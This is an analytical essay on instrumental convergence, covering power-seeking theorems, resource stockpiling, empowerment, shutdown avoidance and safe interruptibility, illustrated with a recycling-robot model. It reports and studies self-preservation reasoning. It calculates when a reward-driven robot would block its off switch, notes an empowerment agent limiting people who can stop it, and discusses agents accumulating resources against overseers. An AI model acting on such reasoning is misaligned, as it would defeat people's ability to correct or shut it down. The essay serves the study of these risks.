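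Premise 1 is hardly controversial, since companies already market agents on this promise. Premise 2 is right about reinforcement, but training has to find a behaviour before it can reinforce it, and in Lausanne it mostly failed to find it when the arena had obstacles.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as power. Most tasks need some resources, as the parcel robot needs charge, but far fewer need more resources than the task uses up. If "power-seeking" includes every trip to a charger, the premise is true but supports only a modest conclusion. Premise 4 holds only if training settles on power-seeking as the method, and an agent might instead ask its user for what it lacks. Premise 5 follows if the trainers score only results, but if they also penalise an agent for taking more than it was given, some power-seeking will lower its score.

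The argument depends most on premise 6. In its favour, the learning rule does not depend on why an agent acted. An agent that gathers resources to finish a task and one that gathers them for their own sake do the same things in training, and Turner pointed out that reinforcing those actions might strengthen either motive. That seems right, and the keys experiment shows that training can leave an agent attached to a means. But the possibility of strengthening either motive does not make training likely to strengthen the wrong one. To show that, we would need a reason to expect networks to learn the wrong motive more easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that means come up more often than ends, which would be one such reason, but this is a conjecture.

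A lasting habit is also different from a lasting desire. The recycling robot's stored value applies to one action at one gauge reading, and the Lausanne robot seems to have learned to go to a light. Neither would look for a second charger. An agent that wanted power in general would need to recognise power in many forms and value all of them. Training on very varied tasks might produce this, since power could be what the successful actions had in common. But varied tasks would also include many in which gathering more power wasted time, and training on those would discourage it.

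Even an agent that valued gaining power might not value it "for the AI's own sake". If it always gathered money and computing time for a user during training, it might come to value the user having them. Turner's premise requires the further step that the agent generalises to valuing its own power instead.

One commenter objected that Turner had described nothing new. The commenter argued that an agent facing many kinds of tasks has good reason to keep some savings, even if it can't say what they are for, just as people buy insurance. Any agent must also stop deliberating at some point and act, so some parts of it will always do the useful thing without further thought. Turner replied that he meant a different case, in which the agent as a whole seeks power even though no wider plan calls for it.

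The two accounts differ in what they predict. An agent that saves as insurance should stop once it knows that savings can no longer help, whereas Turner's agent should keep saving. Neither of Turner's predictions tests this difference. He expected agents to be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and to seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. The commenter thought both were already true of existing systems and fitted the ordinary account just as well.

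### Why a useless means might disappear

The main counterargument is that useless detours reduce reward. A robot that charges for no reason collects fewer cans, and an agent that collects spare keys takes longer to reach the chests. Continued training should therefore favour agents without these habits. The behaviour of the agent with shields supports this, as does the improvement in the coin game when the coin moved in only 2 per cent of levels.

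But several things have to go right. Training has to include situations where the means is useless, and often enough for the loss to show. The agent has to try doing without the means, which the cabled robot never did when it always followed its estimates. The loss also has to be large enough to matter. In the keys game, the extra keys only delayed the reward, so there was little pressure to leave them alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made the cheese-and-dish agent only slightly more robust. And if the reward favours the means, further training strengthens the agent's preference for the means.

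A capable planner seems to need less help, since looking one step ahead is enough for the cabled robot. Suppose it knows about the cable and uses its old stored values for everything after that step. On a low reading, searching is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.21 = 6.59, while recharging is worth 0.9 × 6.90 = 6.21. The robot therefore stops going to the charger at once, although all its stored values are out of date.

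This is a strong reason to doubt that habits like the robot's would survive in more capable agents. But it doesn't apply to a planner that has the means among its final goals, which would plan better ways to get it. We also can't assume that an agent able to plan always does. The rats could evidently take account of what the lever produced, yet after long training they pressed it anyway.

### Telling the explanations apart

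A good experiment would train agents on many tasks in which some resource always helps, then turn off learning and repeat two of the charger tests. Making the resource useless, in a way the agents can detect, would show whether they treat it only as a means. If they still seek it, offering it in an unfamiliar form would help to tell a habit from a final goal. The experimenters could also tell the agents that taking the resource now reduces their task reward, and see whether they still take it.

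Turner's argument suggests that agents will grow more attached to the resource the more often training has reinforced getting it. The opposing view suggests that attachment will fade as training goes on, at least if some tasks make the resource useless. Experimenters could test both predictions by stopping training at several points and counting how many further episodes it takes to remove the behaviour. A habit like the cabled robot's should disappear quickly once the agent tries the alternative.

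The 2025 keys experiment does part of this. It varied how often the agent met spare keys in training, and since the agent could see the whole maze, it could have noticed that chests were scarce. But the experiment did not offer keys in a new form or make the agent give something up to get them, so its results are consistent with either a persistent habit or a desire for keys. Its agents were also networks that chose moves directly, so the results are little evidence about whether an agent that plans would have left the spare keys alone.

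## Why the same means would serve many goals

A charged battery helps a robot deliver parcels, collect cans and polish floors. Omohundro and Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence is much wider, since it also covers goals nobody has thought of yet. To assess that claim, we need a way to count goals.

### Counting goals at the charger

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a nearly empty battery, and its goal concerns only where it ends up. If it keeps driving, the battery runs flat and the robot stays in the corridor for good. If it recharges, it can go to the kitchen, the workshop or the library and stay there.

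We can treat a goal as a ranking of the four possible endings from best to worst, with no ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. Six put the flat battery first, and the other 18 put one of the rooms first. If every ranking is equally common, three quarters of goals favour recharging.

We can get the same answer without listing the rankings. If a ranking puts the flat battery first, swapping the flat battery with the kitchen, the workshop or the library gives three new rankings that favour recharging. No two swaps produce the same ranking, even when they start from different rankings, so for every ranking that favours running flat, at least three favour recharging.

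The same argument would apply to a key that opened three doors, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to batteries. But the result depends on how we divide up the endings. Suppose the robot could choose to run flat by the window, by the stairs or in the doorway, and its goals distinguished between these places. Recharging and running flat would then each lead to three endings, and only half the rankings would favour recharging.

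### The first theorem

Alex Turner's early theorems, which predate his argument about reinforcement, make this kind of counting precise. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of model as the recycling robot's, with states, actions and the chances of moving between states, but they gave rewards for being in a state rather than for collecting cans. They then asked what the best policy would be under each of many different reward functions.

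They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the value of the state under the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

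In the corridor, suppose each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A robot with a flat battery gets the same reward forever, which is ½ on average, so its power is ½. A recharged robot can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of three such numbers is ¾ on average, so its power is ¾.

These figures depend on which rewards we average over. If only the flat battery had a reward, running flat would give the robot the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most reward functions" that didn't depend on one choice of rewards to average over. They took a reward function, shuffled its rewards among the states in every possible way, and called the resulting set an orbit. For example, if we count only the endings, a reward function that gives 1 to the flat battery and 0 to each room has four versions, and three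 of them favour recharging.

A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in the theorem's sense, if in every orbit it holds for at least as many versions as its opposite does. Every version counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to train a robot on it. So even if the theorem starts from a single known reward function, it describes the set of that function's shuffled versions.

The argument also needs a symmetry in which swapping some states turns the options after running flat into part of the options after recharging. The corridor easily meets this condition, because staying flat forever corresponds to staying in the kitchen forever.

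The results also depend on how far ahead the robot looks. Some hold for every discount factor, but they require the two sets of options to match step by step. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because the robot runs flat at once but has to spend a step at the charger before it reaches a room. Other results require a weaker match but assume that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the states it keeps returning to matter.

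With independent random rewards, we can work out what happens in between. Let f be the reward for the flat battery, c the reward for being at the charger and m the reward for the best room. If the robot keeps driving, it gets f forever. If it recharges, it gets c for one step and then m forever. Recharging is better when

(1 − γ)c + γm > f.

Since f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below the left-hand side equals the average of the left-hand side, which is

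(1 − γ) × ½ + γ × ¾ = ½ + γ/4.

A robot that optimises only for the next step favours recharging half the time. This rises to 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and approaches 75 per cent as γ approaches 1.

The long-run result applies to shutdown because a shut-down agent can't move on to any other state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

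The theorem describes where an agent ends up more than how it gets there. Gaining power can even be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a state with power ¾ or to one with power ⅔. From the stronger state, it can still reach every place where it could settle from the weaker one, but with random rewards, going to the weaker state is optimal two thirds of the time. Similarly, a full battery would have given the recycling robot more options, but with one last letter to deliver, it did better to go straight to the address.

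The paper's suggestion that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture. Its proofs cover only optimal policies in models with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in.

### Agents that don't maximise reward

Trained agents are rarely optimal. More fundamentally, Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards doesn't generally produce an agent that is trying to get reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent that has never been rewarded for thinking about its reward button needn't want to press it, even if pressing it would bring the most reward.

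A robot may also stop exploring too early and miss the best policy, as the recycling robot could. A theorem about the best policy would then predict the wrong behaviour.

Turner later wrote that his first power-seeking paper relied very heavily on the mistaken idea that reward is the agent's target, and that his second did less so. He still found the mathematics beautiful, but he came to think that optimal policies were a misleading way to approach the problem of giving AI systems the goals we intend.

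The second paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, a list of preferences or just a number, and produces a choice. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from running flat to recharging if, for every setting that makes it run flat, a suitable swap within that setting makes it recharge.

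Suppose there are n such swaps, and that applying different swaps, or applying them to different settings, never gives the same result. Then each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that lead to recharging as settings that lead to running flat. The corridor example used the same argument with n = 3. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to recharging as to running flat, so the new one also shows how strong the tendency is.

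Some very simple robots meet the condition. One might take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and run flat only on a 1, so five of the six settings lead to recharging. Another might ignore its setting and pick one of the four endings at random, so it would recharge three quarters of the time. Both are retargetable, so the "tendency to seek power" in the title need not involve wanting anything. A robot that always ran flat, whatever its setting, would not be retargetable.

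Counting settings favours survival only when the goal concerns what happens later. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that only going down the ladder avoids death, and that the agent chooses its first move by how much it values the move itself. By the same counting, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves, so most settings lead to death. Likewise, a low-battery robot with one action for charging and four for driving would usually run out of power if its goal attached random values to the actions and it ignored their consequences.

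Turner and Tadepalli used the same game to study training. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explored too poorly to train an agent that left the first room, so rewards in other rooms couldn't affect what the agent learned. An algorithm that explored better might find a sword three rooms away. The trained agent would then leave if the sword was worth more than the key in the first room, and swapping the two rewards would make it stay.

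They speculated that better training methods will be more retargetable, because designers want methods that can teach many tasks. This seems plausible, and it fits the Lausanne experiment, where changing the reward for reaching the charger would have made little difference when obstacles kept the robot from finding it. But even if a method can teach many tasks, people won't necessarily choose those tasks at random.

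### Goals that fit the training

People choose rewards deliberately, and training makes an agent more likely to pursue some goals than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. We may therefore learn little about a trained agent by counting all possible goals.

One response is to count only the goals that training leaves open. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assumed that an agent learns some goal, which they treated as its own reward function. They called a goal training-compatible if the trained agent's action was the best one for that goal in every state visited during training. In the coin game described earlier, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both compatible, because the coin was always at the end.

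The agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Training doesn't constrain how much the agent values the states it can reach from there. We can therefore swap the rewards of any two of these states, and any goal compatible with training will remain so.

Suppose a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it could collect another state's reward repeatedly. If we give that other state shutdown's large reward, staying on becomes the better choice. If the agent can reach and revisit n states often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make it avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

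"Often enough" means that the agent's visits, discounted for delay, add up to more than one. If the robot reaches a room after k steps and stays there, its discounted visits add up to γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is above 1 for any room up to 22 steps away. With γ = 0.5, it is above 1 only for a room one step away. So again, a more far-sighted agent can visit more states often enough.

The proof also requires that rewards are never negative. This matters because ending the agent's life can be the best choice when every further step brings a penalty, as it was for some of the drones. The agent must also be unable to reach any state it visited in training from the new state. A robot carried to an unfamiliar building might meet this condition, but only if it couldn't drive home.

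The assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random is the hardest to accept. It implies that a robot trained to deliver parcels in one building could attach any value to each room in the next. We would expect the robot to judge a new room by its resemblance to rooms it knows. The agent in the coin game behaved like this. The goal it had learned was wrong but hardly random, and it carried on to the end of the level although the coin was somewhere else.

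The same applies to a flat battery. Many robots that learn to recharge have run flat during training, as the recycling robot did in its first life, so a flat battery is not a new kind of state for them. We could count running flat in the new building as a different state from running flat in the old one, but only if we assumed that the robot's experience in the old building told it nothing about the new one.

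Counting compatible goals is still a useful warning that good behaviour in training leaves many goals possible. To turn the count into a probability, we would need to know which of those goals training tends to produce. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions more generally how much we can learn from the theorems about risks to humanity.

### Where the extra quarter comes from

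Even if an agent's goals are random, it isn't obvious that most of Bostrom's list follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent with random desires and asked what it would rationally do. He distinguished the claim that resources, power and so on would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

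He made three assumptions about an agent with random desires: we expect it to like every possible world equally well, it is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. He proved that in any one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either option.

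This is consistent with the three quarters in the corridor, because there the robot also gets a second choice, which room to go to after recharging. Suppose instead that a lift takes it to the kitchen, the workshop or the library at random. The robot then has to compare the flat battery with the average of the three rooms, and independent random rewards favour recharging only half the time, so the extra quarter comes entirely from being able to choose the room.

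Gallow did find a bias towards options that leave the agent with more choices later, which is consistent with the corridor case. He also found a bias towards keeping its present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The remaining bias, which appears when there are three or more options, is towards leaving less to chance.

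To see why, suppose one option leads to a certain world and another gives an even chance of four. The agent's opinion of the first is its opinion of that one world, which may be very high or very low. Its opinion of the second is an average of four, so extremes tend to cancel out. If the desires follow the usual bell curve, the spread of possible opinions about an option is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

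where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of the different worlds. This is 1 for the certain option and ½ for the even chance of four. The option with the wider spread is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. In Gallow's illustration with three options, their chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

That bias can work against survival. Gallow pointed out that a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying. Similarly, it is easier to predict what a robot will do tomorrow if its battery is flat than if it can roam the building.

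He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and concluded that assuming random desires gives only weak support to Bostrom's fears. An agent may still often want these things, but we can't infer that it would if we know only that it is instrumentally rational, and not what its goals are. We would also need to know what choices it faces and what it would give up by taking each option.

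*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, argues that these arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. For the robot with one last letter, recharging first would have promoted delivery in the sense of making it more likely, but the delay still made recharging the worse choice.

### Power without reinforcement learning

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defended a limited version of the claim without assuming that the agent collects a reward at every step. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and can value the final outcomes in any way. They choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

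Each position in the tree gives an agent a set of lotteries, which are the combinations of chances it could bring about from there. In the simplest of Tarsney's four senses, one position gives more power than another if it allows all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proved that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

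Tarsney thought that survival usually satisfies this definition, at least approximately, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Much of the apparent disagreement with Gallow comes from how the two describe outcomes. Gallow's possible worlds include which option the agent chose, so a robot that sits idle with a full battery is in a different world from one that has run flat, and a robot might prefer either world. If we ignore that difference, recharging leaves the robot every possibility it would have had with a flat battery and adds some.

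Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so Tarsney also compared positions after swapping outcomes, much as Turner did. Using only swapping and simple inclusion, he could show that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, but not always more likely.

He also proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face an equal chance of the other three. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest at a sixth.

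| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The entries give each agent's chance of an outcome it wants. The first agent should rule out the bad outcome, and the second should make its favourite outcome more likely. We can't say which position most agents would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common, so it's no use asking which position gives more power.

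This problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The content agent and the demanding one would both find that position at least nearly as good as any other, and most agents would accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it. Tarsney therefore thought the argument is most predictive where such power is within reach. It might predict rather little in a world with many powerful parties, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other things.

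He didn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Training might make them predictably averse to seeking power, or give them values close enough to ours that it would be harmless for them to have power. His result drops some of the special assumptions in the earlier theorems, but it still doesn't show that what holds for random goals also holds for trained ones.

### The recycling robot again

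The corridor was designed to suit the theorems. They show less about the starker variant of the recycling robot, which cannot stand still and is never rescued. To apply the long-run theorem, we assign rewards to the robot's three states (high charge, low charge and flat) instead of to collecting cans. A robot that always recharges when its charge is low spends two thirds of its time on high charge and one third on low, while one that searches on low charge eventually runs flat and stays flat.

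We can shuffle two simple reward functions, one with a single rewarding state and one with two.

| High | Low | Flat | Average reward if it recharges | Average reward if it runs flat | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | Recharge |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | Recharge |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Run flat |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Recharge |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | Run flat |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | Run flat |

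When one state carries a reward, two of the three versions favour recharging, but when two states carry a reward, two of the three favour running flat. So it isn't true here that most reward functions, in Turner's sense of "most", favour recharging. The symmetry fails because the robot can stay flat forever but can't stay on high or low charge, and no swap of states changes that.

If we now let the robot stand still without using charge, it can settle in any of the three states, and the theorem applies. If the three rewards are all different, then in two thirds of their possible orderings the robot should avoid ending up flat. But when low charge has the highest reward, a robot already on low charge should stand still. It should go to the charger only when high charge has the highest reward, which is the case in one third of the orderings.

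The theorems establish a tendency to recharge for the corridor robot, which must recharge to reach any of the rooms. At least three quarters of the possible orderings of its four endings favour recharging, provided that the robot gives enough weight to the long run and that its choices follow its goal. The theorems don't establish that training will find the charger, or that a trained robot's goal is typical of the set of possible goals. A can-collecting robot has one particular reward function, and we know recharging is its best policy because we worked out that a full battery leads to more cans.

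## Keeping a battery charged, stockpiling and gaining power

A can-collecting robot has nothing more to gain from a charger once its battery is full, and the robot that evolved in Lausanne avoided its charger at full charge. A tendency like this is satiable, meaning it stops once the agent has enough. Worries about instrumental convergence mostly concern agents that would keep acquiring more.

Some of the confusion comes from using one name for several kinds of behaviour. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, calls power-seeking an umbrella term that covers gaining influence, maintaining it and preserving one's options. For a robot, separating upkeep, reserves and control is helpful. Upkeep, such as recharging, replaces what the work uses up. Building a reserve means storing more than the present job needs, in case the supply fails. Gaining control over others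 means limiting what they can do, for instance by locking the charger room so nobody else can use the charger or cut its power. A robot that needs to go on working may have a reason for all three, but some of these reasons stop applying much sooner than others.

### How large a reserve is worth having

Suppose a robot expects its charger to fail once. The outage lasts at least one step and has a 0.5 chance of continuing after each step. The robot can fill spare batteries beforehand, but it loses 1 point for each unit of charge it stores. Each unit lasts one step. If the charge runs out before the charger works again, the robot loses 100 points.

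The chance that the outage outlasts a reserve of n units is (½)ⁿ, so the average cost is

n + 100 × (½)ⁿ.

| Units in reserve | Chance of running out | Average loss from running out | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 12.50 | 15.50 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3.13 | 8.13 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1.56 | 7.56 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 0.78 | 7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.10 | 10.10 |

The best reserve is six units. The sixth unit reduces the average loss by 1.56, which is more than the unit costs, but a seventh would reduce the loss by only 0.78, which is less than the unit costs.

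If the loss is instead 1,000,000, the nineteenth unit saves 1.91 and the twentieth 0.95, so the robot should stop at 19. Making the loss 10,000 times larger only about triples the reserve, because each doubling of the loss justifies one more unit. An agent can therefore treat running out as a disaster and still have little use for a huge stockpile.

### What removes the limit

One way to remove the limit is to make the resource completely free, because even a very low price keeps the best reserve small. If the loss is 100, the best reserve is 13 units when each unit costs 0.01 instead of 1, and still only 26 when each costs a millionth. At a price of zero, every extra unit helps a little, but the thirtieth reduces the expected loss by less than 0.0000001, so the robot would do better to spend its time on almost anything else.

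It matters more whether extra resources let the robot achieve more of its goal. Suppose the robot can use spare charge to deliver extra parcels, and each unit brings in work worth 1.20. Every unit is then worth buying whether or not there is an outage, so the robot should buy as many as it can. This is true only while the returns stay high enough. If the robot does the best jobs first, so that the nth unit brings in 10/n, every unit after the tenth brings in less than the robot gives up to get it. A robot with ten parcels to deliver will run out of uses for charge, but one whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible may not.

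Rivals can also remove the limit. Suppose two robots share an emergency charger, and whichever has the larger reserve gets to use it and avoids the loss of 100. If one robot has six units, the other can secure the charger with seven. The first then has the same reason to get eight. Outbidding the other remains worthwhile until the reserve costs nearly 100, the whole amount at stake. If the loss is 1,000,000, the contest can continue to nearly a million units, compared with 19 for a robot on its own. A rival also creates a reason to interfere, since draining the other robot's spare batteries would work as well as filling more of one's own. (A timetable for the charger would remove both incentives.)

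Uncertainty about the outage can raise the limit a lot, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose the robot doesn't know the chance that the outage continues after each step, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the outage outlasts n units is then 1/(n + 1), which falls much more slowly than (½)ⁿ. The best reserve is 9 units for a loss of 100 and 999 units for a loss of 1,000,000. So a cautious agent that knows little about its surroundings might stockpile a great deal even without rivals or open-ended goals.

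### Empowerment

Some researchers have proposed building robots that try to keep their options open. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), the computer scientist Christoph Salge explains empowerment, an idea he studied with Daniel Polani. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. It is high when different actions lead to different results, and it falls when the agent loses an ability. In information theory terms, it is a channel capacity, which here means how much information can pass from the agent's actions to its later sensations. If each action always has the same result, the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

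A hypothetical robot in a long corridor can stand still without using charge, or use one unit of charge to move one place left or right. It senses only its position.

| Charge | Places within reach in 3 steps | Empowerment | Places within reach in 10 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 7 | 2.81 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
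| 10 | 7 | 2.81 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

A robot that tried to keep its empowerment high would have a reason to recharge even without a task or reward, since a flat battery leaves it with no influence. The interviewer remarks that a Roomba programmed to seek its charging station when its battery runs low could be said to have an "extremely rudimentary form of empowerment". This fairly describes the effect of docking, which preserves the vacuum's ability to act. But it explains little about why the vacuum docks, because the vacuum follows a fixed rule and never estimates its empowerment.

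The table also shows that an agent has no use for charge it won't need within its planning horizon. Salge and Polani saw something similar in a video game when they gave a computer-controlled companion the aim of preserving the human player's empowerment as well as its own. The companion looked only two or three steps ahead. If the player had ten health points, it gave no weight to the loss of the first eight or nine, and it occasionally shot the player. Salge said that an agent that looked much further ahead would take into account that spare health might be useful later. The problem went away in the game once losing health also limited what a character could do.

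The same companion also avoided every position where the player could kill it. Its model assumed that people act at random, so the player might shoot it at any moment. The researchers fixed this with a "trust assumption", under which the companion predicted that the player would never take away its empowerment. They also gave the player's empowerment slightly more weight than the companion's own. Without such additions, an agent that acts to keep its options open will treat a person who can stop it as a hazard, and it may try to limit what that person can do.

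### Three claims about power

Wanting some power is still a long way from wanting all of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about instrumental convergence tend to run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
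3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to support than the one before. The first is about individual goals, while the second is about agents, which usually have several goals. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is also about how much power agents would seek. Most people want to be paid, but few steal to get rich. Very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks that is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

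The robot with six spare units shows how the second claim can hold without the third, because it deliberately builds up a reserve and then stops adding to it.

Thorstad also considers the argument that AI systems will pursue power to excess because their goals will be misaligned, meaning undesirable from a human point of view. He replies that misalignment can be minor, as in a system that values green tea slightly too highly. The third claim requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh it. He doubts that training would produce such large errors in systems that understand human morality well. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may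 not match what it would do if it had the means.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which avoid shutdown would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that their theorems don't support this conjecture. He thinks shutdown avoidance is mainly relevant to whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, and doesn't show that an agent would try.

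He considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that agents preserve their options, and more resources mean more options. But disempowering people could also close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with, and an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But in the theorems, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to seek it.

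Thorstad adds a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the corridor example used to explain the theorems, a charged robot could settle in one of three rooms. If Dreamland has nine states, there are 12 possible endings, and three quarters of all rankings put a Dreamland state first. The same counting that favoured recharging now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, but that reply relies on assumptions about what the agent values rather than on counting states.

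Thorstad is criticising the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that by 2070 some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and that this will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity. One reply to Thorstad is that this premise needs only "some such misaligned systems", while Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents. If people build very many agents, one unusual agent might be enough. This is a good point about how many agents must go wrong, but we would still need a reason to expect any of them to go that far.

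The example with two robots and one charger shows that an agent can have a reason to accumulate resources in certain cases. People who can switch an agent off are like the rival robot, so the agent's incentive to accumulate depends on what they can do to stop it. Thorstad accepts that avoiding shutdown would lead to accumulation if agents saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. That is more likely for an agent with an open-ended goal and near-absolute power within reach, the situation in which Tarsney found the general argument most predictive, than for an agent that could finish its job before anyone objected. So Thorstad seems right that shutdown avoidance alone doesn't lead to accumulation, but an agent in conflict with its overseers could well have a reason to accumulate.

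### An empty battery and an off switch

A robot rewarded for a task has the same kind of reason to avoid being switched off as to avoid a flat battery. In the recycling model, where a dead robot earns nothing, a full battery was worth 6.90 cans at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose there is a probability p that someone is about to switch the robot off for good, and the robot could spend one step blocking the switch. Being switched off, like running out of charge, leads to a state worth zero, so carrying on is worth (1 − p) × 6.90, while blocking is worth 0.9 × 6.90 = 6.21. Blocking is therefore worth more whenever p is above 10 per cent.

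People and animals often accept an interruption they would rather avoid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey. A robot could similarly prefer working to being off, recharge whenever its battery is low, and still stop when someone asks.

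Thorstad suggests that an agent might stop when asked because the request is evidence that something is wrong, and because the agent may care about respecting what people want. The first reason depends on what the agent values. If the recycling robot thinks that one request in ten prevents some damage, it should stop only if preventing that damage is worth more than 69 cans to it. A robot rewarded only for cans would ignore a request made to protect the furniture.

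Current language models mostly stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven and found average non-compliance between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent on three sets of tasks. It is harder to say whether this will hold for more capable agents. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, considers training agents to be averse to resisting shutdown, but worries that they may learn the wrong lesson because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it delays its shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

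An agent could also be designed to seek shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, since it would shut down instead of working.

### Leaving interruptions out of the lesson

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced safe interruptibility, which aims to let people interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment.

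Suppose the recycling robot finds one can per step in the west wing and 0.8 in the east wing. A supervisor in the west wing takes control of the robot on half the steps and makes it stand still. If training counts those steps as a result of searching there, searching in the west wing is worth only half a can per step, so the robot learns to go east and in effect avoids the supervisor. If training leaves those steps out when it estimates the value of searching, the west wing is still worth one can per step and the robot keeps searching there.

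Training can still count a flat battery as an ordinary result of searching too long. The robot then learns to recharge but not to avoid the supervisor, although a flat battery and the supervisor can both stop its work.

Q-learning, the method the recycling robot used earlier, is well suited to this. If the supervisor makes the robot stand still, the result changes only the estimate for standing still, not the one for searching. The target also uses the highest estimate in the next state, as if the robot were free to choose its best action from then on, even if the supervisor is about to take over again.

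The drawback of this feature is that if the supervisor stops the robot because the floor is wet, the robot learns nothing from being stopped and will drive towards the wet floor again. The method also controls only what the robot learns from its rewards, so a planner with a model of the supervisor could still work out that it would collect more cans in the east wing.

### Not minding how long life lasts

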